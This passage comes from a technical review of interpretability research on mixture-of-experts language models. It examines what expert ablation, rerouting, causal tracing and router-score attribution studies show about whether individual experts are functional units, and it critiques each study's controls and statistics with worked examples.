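None of this identifies an expert that handles only code. The pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B keeps half of its experts, 3,072 in all, and can still answer many of the multiple-choice questions. Many of the remaining experts may be general-purpose ones that are also needed for code.

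### Turning experts up and down

Changing how strongly the router favours an expert is a gentler method than removing the expert. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What Gets Activated* to study two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Domain experts run often and predictably on one kind of text. Driver experts are those for which a small change in router score most changes the model's predictions.

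The score for domain experts is (1 − *H*) × *A*, where *A* is the share of inputs on which the expert runs and *H* is the average of −*p* log *p* for its gate weight *p*. The (1 − *H*) term is meant to raise the score of experts with certain routing, but it also raises the score of experts with very small gate weights. An expert with *p* = 0.05 has an *H* of 0.15, and one with *p* = 0.37 has an *H* of 0.37, so the expert with the smaller weight looks more certain. Each score also uses only one domain, so an expert that runs on everything can score highly in all of them.

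Hu and colleagues then multiplied the router scores of the chosen experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. They tested school mathematics, general knowledge and recognizing emotions in dialogue. Raising the scores improved accuracy for every model on every task, and lowering them reduced it. On mathematics, lowering the scores of DeepSeek-MoE's driver experts cut accuracy from 84.6% to 75.8%, and lowering those of its domain experts cut it to 81.3%.

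These experts clearly take part in the tasks, but Hu and colleagues report no comparison with random experts, so the drops may be no larger than those for other experts that run as often. The results also show signs of errors. On mathematics, raising domain experts and raising driver experts give accuracies that are identical to four decimal places in all three models. This can't be because the two groups contain the same experts, since lowering them gives different results. For emotions, the text and the table differ on which figures belong to which group.

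*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence by comparing routing on the same passages in English and 12 other languages. Different languages mostly used different experts in the first and last layers but shared many in the middle layers. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirms this pattern.

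They then looked for individual specialists. They counted an expert as multilingual if it ran on a much larger share of tokens in some non-English language than in English, and as a mathematics or medicine expert if it ran on a much larger share of tokens in that subject than in general text. At a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of four models was both multilingual and a subject specialist.

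Bandarkar and colleagues take this as striking evidence that language and reasoning are separate. But specialists this extreme are rare, and two small groups of experts chosen at random would seldom overlap. In gpt-oss-20b, they found only nine mathematics experts among the 512 in the middle layers. If those layers also had 20 multilingual experts, the two groups would share only about a third of an expert on average by chance.

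Suppressing multilingual experts in the middle layers, or subject experts in the early and late layers, did little harm. Suppressing each kind in the other layers caused large drops in performance, although the paper gives no figures for these. So whether a specialist is needed depends on which layer it is in, and we couldn't learn that by counting its tokens.

Suppressing experts never improved the models, but boosting some of them did. When the researchers boosted the middle-layer experts that each model uses for mathematics in English, average accuracy on mathematics in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models. A similar boost for medicine raised accuracy by about one point. The researchers tuned the strength of the boost and the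 choice of experts for each model, which may account for part of these gains.

Still, disturbing a trained model usually makes it worse, so even a small improvement is hard to explain unless the boosted experts do something useful for mathematics in several languages. To show that these experts are useful only for mathematics, the researchers would also have to test how boosting or removing them affects unrelated tasks.

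### Restoring a fact one expert at a time

Experimenters can also work in the opposite direction, damaging the whole computation and then restoring one piece. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, using prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They measured the model's preference for the true answer, Virginia, over a false one, Milan, as the difference between the two words' scores.

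1. Run the intact prompt and store what each expert contributes at the last position.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, here the name of the road, so that the preference shrinks.
3. Replace one MoE layer's output at the last position with the stored output, and measure how much of the preference returns.
4. Repeat step 3 for a single expert, by adding the difference between its stored contribution and its contribution in the noisy run.

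The experiment used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. The controls were other experts in the same layer that ran on the same intact prompt.

| Preference restored | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the whole MoE layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| By the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| By the chosen expert, minus controls | +0.40 | −0.18 |

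In Qwen3, expert 69 alone restored 51% as much as its whole layer did, although eight experts run in that layer. Its advantage persisted when Lu and colleagues compared it with experts of similar gate weight and scaled the contributions to equal length. Inserting its contribution from a different fact restored nothing, so the effect depended on the fact.

But the noise lowered the preference by about 5.7 on average, and the whole layer recovered only roughly 16% of that loss. Expert 69 recovered about 8%. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 takes part in recalling these facts, but most of the recall happens elsewhere.

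The results by type of fact hint that expert 69 has a more specific role, mainly helping to produce place names. Restoring it added more than 1.0 for the country or region where something is, the location of a headquarters and a person's place of work, but almost nothing for musical genres or positions in sports teams. Each type had only five to seven prompts, so this evidence is limited. A good test would be to remove the expert while the model processes text about places and text about music, then compare the effects.

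In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert that ran beside it. The pair restored the layer's full effect, which has to be roughly true because the layer's output is the sum of the two. Lu and colleagues add that the pair beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.30, but this is an easy comparison because most random pairs contain neither of the experts that ran on the intact prompt, and an expert that ran in neither version of the prompt contributes zero. The pair also beat other pairs of experts that had run in at least one version, by 0.18, which is a fairer test. The experiment can't show that the two experts do something together that neither does alone.

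### When nothing seems to fail

When removing an expert causes no measured harm, the expert may have had no function, but the test may also have missed the harm. Salomone and colleagues found that Command A+ scored close to the maximum on a reading test in several languages, so they couldn't use accuracy on that test to determine whether a language family was selective. Measurements of loss can have the same problem, because many tokens are so predictable that almost any part of the model could get them right, and these tokens pull the average effect towards zero. It would help to report the worst-affected tokens separately, as Engmann and colleagues did when they silenced several experts at once.

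Unnatural states cause the opposite error by making an expert look more important than it is. After a removal, later layers receive vectors unlike those in training, and may fail for that reason alone. Random controls measure this general damage, which can be large. In Command A+, removing random groups of 16 experts raised the loss on Arabic by up to 0.64. General damage can't easily explain why removing the Arabic family did nearly three times as much harm to Arabic, or why pruned models lost so much more on exam questions than on code. It could explain results that lack such a comparison, including the drops that Hu and colleagues report.

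The hardest objection to answer with these experiments is that other parts of the model may compensate for the missing experts. When Salomone and colleagues barred a family of experts, the router filled every gap with another expert, so a small effect shows only that the substitutes were good enough. Engmann and colleagues didn't allow substitutes, but the other active experts in the layer still ran, and later layers could make up for the loss. An expert could therefore have a real function in the intact model even if removing it had no visible effect in either experiment. Running both kinds of removal on the same experts would help show which ones have capable substitutes.

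## Can other experts do the same work?

Silencing an expert shows whether the model needs its output, but we have to substitute another expert to learn whether the model needs that particular one.

When Salomone and colleagues removed experts, the router chose other experts to replace them, and it presumably chose suitable ones. Choosing the replacements at random is a harsher test.

### Random experts in one layer

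In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three released models. In each model, they ignored the router of one MoE layer and assigned tokens to that layer's experts at random. They did this for every MoE layer in the deeper half of the model, one at a time, and averaged the model's accuracy on five tasks.

| Model | Learned router | One layer random | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
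| Qwen1.5-MoE | 67.9% | 66.3% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 54.2% | 53.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.0% | 72.1% | 1.0 |

If 8 of Qwen3's 128 experts are chosen at random, an average of only 0.5 match the router's picks. Yet the model loses only one point when it uses these random sets. Huang and colleagues infer that the experts within a deep layer are only weakly differentiated.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Randomising one layer of Qwen3 leaves its other 47 MoE layers and all of its attention layers intact. The residual stream still carries everything that earlier layers added, and later layers may correct some of the damage. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the shared experts also keep running in the randomised layer.

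The losses also need to be compared with what the model would lose if the layer's experts added nothing at all. Suppose the model loses one point when experts are chosen at random. If it would also lose about one point without any experts, random experts are no better than none, and the layer's whole contribution depends on the learned choice. If it would lose ten points without them, random experts still provide nine tenths of the layer's contribution.

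Small losses can also add up. If randomising any one of the 24 layers in the deeper half of Qwen3 caused a one-point loss, and these losses were additive, randomising all 24 would cause a 24-point loss.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on small models of their own, with eight experts per layer and one active. Randomising a layer lowered the score of a conventional model by 1.3 points and that of a differently trained model by 3.3 points. In the second model, every layer could at first use every expert, and each expert was then permanently assigned to one layer based on how much the layers had used it. Both models had the same number of experts per layer, so it seems that training, as well as architecture, affects how replaceable experts are. The researchers call this a sensitivity test rather than a causal one because randomising a layer also rescales the gate weights.

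### Random experts in several layers

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a result on several layers in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*. Developers make a merged model by combining the weights of several separately trained specialist models. To check their methods, the researchers damaged two merged versions of OLMoE by shuffling the router's scores among the experts. They used two shuffles per model and tested each on 256 science exam questions.

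| Layers shuffled | Accuracy in the four runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.8% |
| 1 | 48.8% to 53.1% |
| 4 | 36.3% to 38.3% |
| All 16 | 18.0% to 24.6% |

Shuffling one layer made no measurable difference. Shuffling four lowered the score by 12 to 15 points, although four times the worst single-layer loss is only about 8, so the damage in this model grows faster than single-layer tests suggest. With every layer shuffled, the model did no better than guessing among four options, so it can't work with arbitrary experts throughout.

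We can't infer from these figures what would happen to the three models in the first table. Shuffling can send all tokens of one kind to the same wrong expert, whereas random assignment spreads them out. The shuffled layers could also be anywhere in the model, and early layers may be more sensitive than deep ones.

### How unlike experts produce similar sums

Wang, Gu and colleagues mainly studied how routing changes when developers merge models. They examined DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3, each merged in two ways. Depending on the model and method, the merged model routed tokens to a different set of experts than the specialist model did in 26.5% to 54.3% of cases, counting each token at each layer separately. Other researchers had treated such changes as a fault to repair.

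To see whether the changes mattered, they took 727 cases in which the specialist's expert set differed from the merged model's. In each case, they ran the merged model's experts twice on the same hidden state from that model, once with each set, and compared the outputs by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction.

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Most similar pair of a leaving and an entering expert | 0.04 to 0.10 |
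| Whole output of the two expert sets | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Whole output when random experts enter instead | 0.75 to 0.86 |

So the experts that entered did almost nothing like what the departing ones had done, yet the layer's output barely changed direction. This is less mysterious than it sounds. Take four experts whose outputs are all at right angles:

P = (1, 0, 0, 0), Q = (0, 1, 0, 0), R = (0, 0, 1, 0), S = (0, 0, 0, 1)

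One route runs P, Q and R with gate weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another runs S in place of R. The outputs are

(0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1)

R and S have a cosine similarity of 0, but the two sums have a similarity of 0.45/0.46, or 0.98. The sums are similar because P and Q supply most of both, not because S makes up for the loss of R. The measurements on real models are consistent with this explanation, since swapping only the lowest-scoring selected expert gave similarities of 0.95 to 0.99.

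The random alternatives kept the experts that the two sets had in common, which explains why they still reached 0.75 to 0.86. The specialist's sets did better by 0.11 to 0.15, but this doesn't show that routers find substitutes that suit the token, because the random alternatives also assigned the gate weights at random. In the example, suppose S again replaces R, but the weights of P, Q and S are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The output is then (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.3), and its similarity to the first sum drops to 0.52. Averaged over all six ways of assigning the three weights, the similarity is 0.65, even though the substitute is always S. Misplaced weights could therefore account for some or all of the advantage. A fairer control would leave the weights of the common experts unchanged and randomise only the new experts.

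A cosine similarity of 0.90 is also less close than it sounds. At 0.90, two vectors of equal length differ by 45% of their length, and even at 0.98 they differ by 20%. Cosine similarity also ignores any difference in length.

To look for effects on the models' answers, Wang, Gu and colleagues made the merged models use the specialists' routes in every layer. Accuracy on science questions changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. Each test had only 256 questions, or 64 for Qwen3, so it could easily have missed a real change of a point or two.

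If these results hold more widely, the weighted sum survives a change of route, and the unit preserved on a given token is closer to the expert set than to any one expert. More precisely, that unit may be the few experts in the set with large gate weights. The identity of an expert with a small weight then carries little information about what the layer did. The same expert may have a large weight on the next token, where replacing it would matter much more. This differs from the equal performance of Ternovtsii and Bilak's differently designed models, because here the alternatives exist inside one trained model.

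### Overlapping inputs, different operations

Experts in a layer that produce such different outputs may also each handle their own kind of input. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) tested this with the Expert Subspace Separation Index, which compares the hidden states that the router sends to each expert.

For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best capture how its incoming hidden states vary. Together these directions span a subspace. The distance between two subspaces is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are entirely at right angles. Any such distance is hard to interpret alone, so the index divides it by a yardstick, the distance between an expert's subspace and the subspaces of small clusters of that expert's own inputs:

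index = average distance between experts / average distance within an expert

In layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two averages are 0.850 and 0.836, so the index is 1.02. Across 18 layers in six open models, the index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. The inputs of two experts therefore typically differ about as much as one expert's inputs differ from a local sample of themselves. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that each expert has its own separate region of inputs.

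However, the index has a low maximum. Distances can't exceed 1, so in that layer of Qwen3 the index couldn't exceed 1/0.836, or 1.20, even if no two experts had any direction in common. The plain distance is easier to interpret. A distance of 0.850 means that two experts' subspaces overlap by 1 − 0.850², or 28%, on average, while random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 6%. The experts' inputs clearly overlap, but they are far from identical.

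*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) uses the Jacobian to compare what experts do to their inputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an expert's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Liu averaged this table over a dataset for each expert in three layers of Mixtral and three of Qwen1.5-MoE, then compared the experts' tables by cosine similarity. The average similarities were between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mixtral and about 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

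Liu also measured the distance between the experts' input subspaces, using five directions per expert. The average distances ranged from 2.06 to 2.69, which correspond to typical angles of 53 to 69 degrees. Subspaces entirely at right angles would be 3.51 apart. Liu concludes that experts are locally decorrelated operators on overlapping subspaces, meaning they do different things to partly similar inputs.

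Tian and colleagues stress the overlap and Liu stresses both overlap and separation, but their findings about the inputs largely agree. Some of the difference comes from how many directions each study counts. Around the middle of Mixtral, the typical angle is about 65 degrees with Liu's five directions and about 43 degrees with Tian and colleagues' 128. The strongest directions seem to differ more between experts than the rest do.

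The low Jacobian similarities rule out near-copies but not partial substitutes. Each Jacobian is a table with millions of entries, and two tables that large tend to have a similarity near zero unless they are closely related. The comparison also counts input directions that tokens rarely take. Two experts could therefore process most real tokens similarly and still score low.

The studies suggest that a token routed to one expert is often not an unusual input for another, but that the other expert will produce a different output from it. This agrees with the merged models, where the entering and leaving experts had dissimilar outputs. These results do not show how much the difference affects prediction.

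Tian and colleagues tested whether other experts can do the same work by rebuilding expert sets one member at a time, in order of router score, in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Adding the next expert lowered the loss in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091, while adding the last lowered it by only 0.003. They also found that replacing the top expert did more harm than replacing all the other selected experts together in seven of nine layers. So low-ranked experts are often easy to replace, but the top expert usually isn't.

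### Tokens where the choice matters

Averages over whole texts can still hide tokens that depend on one particular set of experts. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such tokens in solutions to hard mathematics problems. They used only solutions that the tested model had written itself and that reached the right answer.

1. At one token and one layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
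2. From these they drew 32 alternative expert sets of the usual size, by adding random noise to the scores. Every set therefore required the same amount of computation.
3. They ran the rest of the model with each set and recorded the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

They then labeled tokens "confident" if the average probability under the alternative sets was above 90%, "fragile" if it was 50% or below, and "ambiguous" if it was in between. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

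| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's set is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On almost four fifths of tokens, the choice among these experts made practically no difference, which helps explain why random routing in one layer does so little harm on average. But on fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability of the actual next token by 20 points. This gap was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8). In the last layers of three other models, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

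Yoon and colleagues conclude that routers choose well on confident tokens but that their choices are uninformative on fragile ones. They attribute this to training, which never compares the selected experts with unselected ones. Load balancing doesn't provide that comparison, because it is based on how many tokens each expert receives, not on how well another set of experts would have predicted a particular token.

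The explanation is sound, but the numbers make the failure look worse than it is. The "best" set is the highest of 33 results, chosen with knowledge of the next token. If the results varied randomly in a bell curve, the highest would usually be about two standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of 10 points would then be enough for a gap of 20, even if no router could have known in advance which set to choose.

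The router's set can be a reasonable choice even if it is rarely the best. If its rank were random, it would be best on 3% of tokens and among the top ten on 30%. On fragile tokens in Qwen3, it was best on only 0.8% but among the top ten on 36.7%. This pattern would be expected from a reasonable, middling choice among more varied alternatives, which produce most of the very good and very bad results. OLMoE's router did considerably better, with its set among the top ten on 59% of fragile tokens.

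A low probability isn't necessarily a mistake. If a solution could continue just as well with "so" or "thus", giving "so" a probability of 40% is sensible, and an expert set that raises it to 60% hasn't improved the model. The researchers warn that the gap may overstate the room for improvement when the actual token came up by chance.

These objections concern how well the router chooses, but there is still evidence that its choice matters. On fragile tokens, changing which experts run in a single layer substantially changes the prediction, which couldn't happen if the experts were interchangeable. The alternatives came from the 32 experts the router rated highest, so they should have been among the more plausible substitutes.

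To test whether the router could learn to make better choices, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, about 0.001% of the parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. On tokens with a high loss, they sampled alternative sets of experts and compared the best one with the router's current choice. If the alternative was better, training raised the scores of experts that were only in that set and lowered the scores of those that were only in the current one.

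They tested the result on two mathematics competitions by measuring how often at least one of *K* attempts was correct. Both models improved slightly at most values of *K*, and the improvement was statistically clear over part of the range. The researchers present this as proof that rerouting alone can help, not as a practical way to improve models.

It is less clear what the new router learned. On unchanged solutions, the expert sets it chose ranked first on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability they gave the actual next token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. A slight change in which tokens counted as fragile may explain part of the fall. Retraining a router also changes the gate weights of experts that would have run anyway, so some of the improvement may come from reweighting the same experts rather than choosing different ones. Keeping the new selections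 but computing the gate weights from the old router's scores would separate the two effects.

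## How do attention, the residual stream and other layers shape what an expert does?

An expert's input is one vector for one position, so any information in it about the surrounding words came through attention. Its output is another vector, which affects the prediction only when a later part of the model uses it. Suppose that removing one expert leaves a model unable to name capital cities, and that no other expert can replace it. That expert would still perform only one step in a computation that other parts begin and finish, and calling it "the capitals expert" might attribute to it what those other parts do. This is the strongest case against treating experts as units, because it applies even to an expert that does well in the removal and replacement tests.

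### One token at one layer

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The capital of Canada is the city of", which a model should continue with "Ottawa". The model makes this prediction at the last word, "of". The following happens at that position in a middle layer.

1. The hidden state comes in from the layer below. It started as the vector for "of", which is the same in every text, and earlier layers have added to it.
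2. Attention adds context. One attention head may copy in information from the position of "Canada", and another from the position of "capital".
3. The model rescales the sum to a standard size (this is normalisation), and the router uses part of the result to select experts.
4. The selected experts run, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream. An expert whose weights link countries to capitals could now add a vector that favours "Ottawa".
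5. Later layers use the new sum. At the same position, it affects which experts run and what they compute. At later positions, attention can copy from it. After the last layer, the model converts what remains into vocabulary scores.

The expert in step 4 can use information about Canada only if attention has already supplied it. The router has the same limitation, although *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) proposes a design that also gives the router a summary of recent attention weights. Context does affect routing in ordinary models, since *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) reports that words in similar contexts go to the same experts more consistently than words in different contexts.

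Li, Wang and colleagues tested the link between attention and routing in Qwen1.5-MoE. They measured its factual recall by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's first choice, ½ if it is the second, and so on. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 cut the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the recall score by 29%. Forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run brought the score back to 85% of its original value.

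If the head was still suppressed at that point, as Li, Wang and colleagues imply, the forced expert recovered about half of the loss, so the head must have supplied something besides the choice of that expert. They report no comparison with other heads or forced experts, so we can't tell how unusual this pair is. They also attribute 28% of the signal behind expert activations to particular heads, but their example has a head in layer 22 influencing an expert in layer 21, which runs before it.

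### Where a router's scores come from

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split router scores by source. They can do this because the hidden state is a sum and the router is linear. Write *r*ᵢ for the router's row for expert *i*, and *c* for the number that normalisation divides by. Leaving out some fixed weights,

score of expert *i* = (*r*ᵢ · token vector + Σ *r*ᵢ · attention outputs + Σ *r*ᵢ · earlier MoE outputs) / *c*

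Each attention output splits further into heads, and each MoE output into experts. A source that adds the same amount to every expert's score does not change which experts are selected, so the researchers measure a source's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts.

Variance is a reasonable measure on average, but it can mislead about a particular choice. In an invented example, a layer has four experts and runs one of them.

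| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token vector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Earlier experts | 3 | 4 | −3 | −4 | 12.5 |
| Total score | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 | |

Expert 1 wins because of attention. It would still win without the earlier experts' contribution, but expert 2 would win without attention's. Measured by variance, however, the earlier experts have 25 times as much influence as attention. Lasy and colleagues use the margin, an expert's lead over its closest rival, which correctly reflects attention's role. Expert 1's margin is 1, with attention contributing 2 and the earlier experts −1.

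Li, Zhang and colleagues applied their method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using web text cut to 32 tokens. In OLMoE, the token's own vector strongly influences the first two routers, but its influence fades quickly after that. In layers 0 to 3, attention usually has more influence than earlier MoE layers, and its influence is mostly local. From layer 4 onwards, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually have the most influence. The other models broadly follow this pattern, although tokens and attention can regain influence near the final layer. These results agree with the earlier finding that token identity dominates routing in the first layers.

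Experts may appear to matter more than attention for routing partly because the method credits each vector to whichever part wrote it last. If attention brings in "Canada" at layer 3 and an expert at layer 5 turns that into "a country whose capital comes next", the expert gets the credit at layer 6, even though its output depended on attention. The 32-token texts also give attention little context to bring in.

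Two experts in OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, stand out for their influence on later layers, which peaks around layer 6 and again near layer 10. Li, Zhang and colleagues deleted each layer 1 expert's contribution to the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15. Deleting expert 9's contribution changed the ranking of the top eight experts far more than deleting any other expert's.

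They then set each expert's output to zero. Removing expert 9 eliminated the unusual influence of both layers, while removing expert 14 left only a little of layer 1's influence. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that both must be present to have much effect on later routing.

The second result has another possible explanation. Expert 14 runs three layers after expert 9, so removing expert 14 can't change what expert 9 wrote. Only *c* in the formula can have changed, and it must have grown. That would happen if expert 14 normally cancels most of what expert 9 adds.

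For example, suppose expert 9 adds (10, 0), expert 14 adds (−9, 0) and the rest of the model adds (0, 1). The sum is (1, 1), with length 1.41. Dividing by this length gives expert 9 a contribution of 7.1 and expert 14 a contribution of −6.4. Without expert 14, the sum is (10, 1), with length 10.05, and expert 9's contribution drops to 1.0 even though its output is the same.

If this is what happens in OLMoE, two of its most influential experts largely offset each other, like the cancelling pair in the second section but in different layers. Deleting only expert 9's contribution would then disturb routing a great deal, because expert 14's contribution would have nothing to offset. Deleting both at once would show the pair's net effect on routing.

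### Direct and rerouted effects

Experts influence later routers, so replacing one expert can change which others run afterwards. The total effect of the replacement then has a direct part and a mediated part. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives the usual definitions from causal inference. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when we hold every later step at its original value, and the mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. For experts, we can hold only the later expert sets fixed and let everything else respond, including attention and gate weights.

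In an invented example, a model's preference for "Ottawa" over "Toronto" is the difference between the two words' scores. Expert A adds 0.5 to this preference, a later expert P adds 0.8, and the rest of the model adds 0.7, for a total of 2.0. Only one expert runs in P's layer. P's router score is 1.0, of which 0.2 comes from A's output, and Q, another expert in that layer, has a score of 0.9.

If B replaces A, B adds only 0.1 to the preference and nothing to P's router score. P's score falls to 0.8, so the router selects Q, which adds 0.3 to the preference.

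| Condition | Later expert | Preference | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | P | 2.0 | |
| A replaced, later routing frozen | P | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| A replaced, later routing free | Q | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The direct effect is −0.4, and rerouting adds another −0.5. On a second prompt, Q might add 1.2 to the preference. With free routing, the preference would then stay at 2.0, and replacing A would appear to do nothing. An ordinary removal test lets later routing change, so it could overstate an expert's own contribution on one prompt and miss it on another.

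Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, made this comparison in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They used 24 multiple-choice questions and intervened at the last position of each prompt, in three chosen layers. They replaced one active expert with one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive ones in two or three of these layers at once. They measured the change in the model's preference for the reference answer over a fixed competitor, first with later routing free to change and then with the later expert sets fixed.

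| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of effect, later routing free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of effect, later expert sets fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Cases in which a later expert set changed | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Average number of later layers that changed | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With the later sets fixed, the effects were on average 91% as large as before in Qwen3.6 and 93% as large in Gemma4. Xu and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean rerouting accounts for only 7% to 9% of an expert's effect. In the invented example, the direct effect has size 0.4 on both prompts, and the total effects have sizes 0.9 and 0, which average 0.45. Fixing the later sets therefore preserves 89% of the average size, even though rerouting changed the results by 0.5 and 0.4.

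The third row of the table is a better guide. Rerouting made a difference equal to 54% of the average effect in Qwen3.6 and 31% in Gemma4. It sometimes strengthened an effect and sometimes weakened it, so these differences mostly cancel out in the averages.

Rerouting also makes effects hard to predict. Xu and colleagues predicted effects from derivatives, which measure how the preference responds to very small changes. With free routing, the average error in Qwen3.6 was 0.055, about half the size of a typical effect. With the later sets fixed, the error fell to 0.0002. Taking derivatives at 20 points instead of five barely helped with free routing, because an expert switch causes a sudden jump that derivatives don't capture.

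Adding an estimate of the later switches reduced the error on these combinations by 45% in Qwen3.6 and 41% in Gemma4. This supports the explanation, but the method takes more computation than running the altered model. In earlier tests at lower numerical precision on one of the question sets, the reduction was only 6% and 14%, respectively.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of each replacement separately and added these effects to predict those of the combinations. The predictions were off by 45% of the average effect in Qwen3.6 and 23% in Gemma4. These errors bear directly on whether an MoE model is nearly decomposable into experts. Experts in different layers clearly interact, although the separate effects still predict much of the combined one. These figures cover only three layers and a single position, and the replacements were unrelated to any function proposed for those experts.

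### A model in which attention finds the task

In the real models, attention and experts both contribute to almost everything. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way their roles could be cleanly separated. Its artificial language consists of templates with two gaps, such as "_ is in _" and "_ is spoken widely in _", and tables of facts that fill the gaps, with entries such as Paris and France, or Hindi and India. A task is one table with its templates.

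They set out to prove that a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and one expert per task can complete these sentences with arbitrarily small error. The first head's output depends only on the template and the position in it, and the second head's output depends only on the subject, such as Paris. The router uses only the first head's output to send the token to the expert for that task. One group of neurons in the expert supplies the next word of the template, and another looks up the subject in the table. The expert needs at most one neuron per word of each template and about one per fact, so a task with five ten-word templates and 200 facts needs at most about 250 neurons.

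The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. According to the theorem, the router finds the right expert after any number of words, but both templates above begin with a subject and "is", so the first head cannot distinguish them after "Hindi is". The construction does work once the templates differ, which they do by the time the model has to supply the fact.

The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer MoE models on sentences built from a public database of facts. Tasks didn't line up with experts under ordinary training, with or without load balancing. They lined up clearly only when the researchers assigned each task an expert and added a penalty for sending its tokens to any other. Accuracy was similar under all three kinds of training.

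So in this simple setting, there was little training pressure to give each task its own expert, which weakens the premise that training rewards a division of labour. But the researchers chose the tasks, and an expert not dedicated to one of them might still have specialised in something else, such as producing a certain kind of word.

### Does dependence rule out a function?

In the theoretical model, the experts depend completely on attention. Without the first head, the router couldn't choose between them, and without the second, the chosen expert's input wouldn't identify the subject to look up. Yet only that expert's weights contain the fact that Paris is in France. Replacing it with the expert for languages would lose the fact, however well attention worked. An expert can therefore store a fact while relying on other parts of the model to select it and supply its input.

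Other components depend on each other in the same way. In dense models, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) traces the activation of single neurons to particular attention heads by multiplying each head's output by the neuron's input weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues use a similar method to split router scores. SAE features also depend on earlier layers to write them and later layers to use them.

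Attention heads are no more independent than experts. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for heads in OLMoE that help to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Others influence the copying heads so that the model doesn't repeat "John", and backup heads become active when researchers disable the copying heads. These interactions don't show that the copying heads lack a function.

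Like attention heads, neurons and features, experts can therefore be real functional units even though they depend on other parts of the model to supply their inputs and use their outputs. This dependence means an expert doesn't recall capitals by itself, but it may still add the capital when the hidden state already contains a country and a request for its capital.

For that claim to be true, the expert has to add information that the hidden state didn't already contain. Researchers could check this by training one simple classifier to predict the capital from the hidden state just before the expert runs, and another to predict it from the state just after. If the first does as well as the second, and removing the expert doesn't make the model worse at recalling the capital, then earlier parts of the model had already retrieved it.

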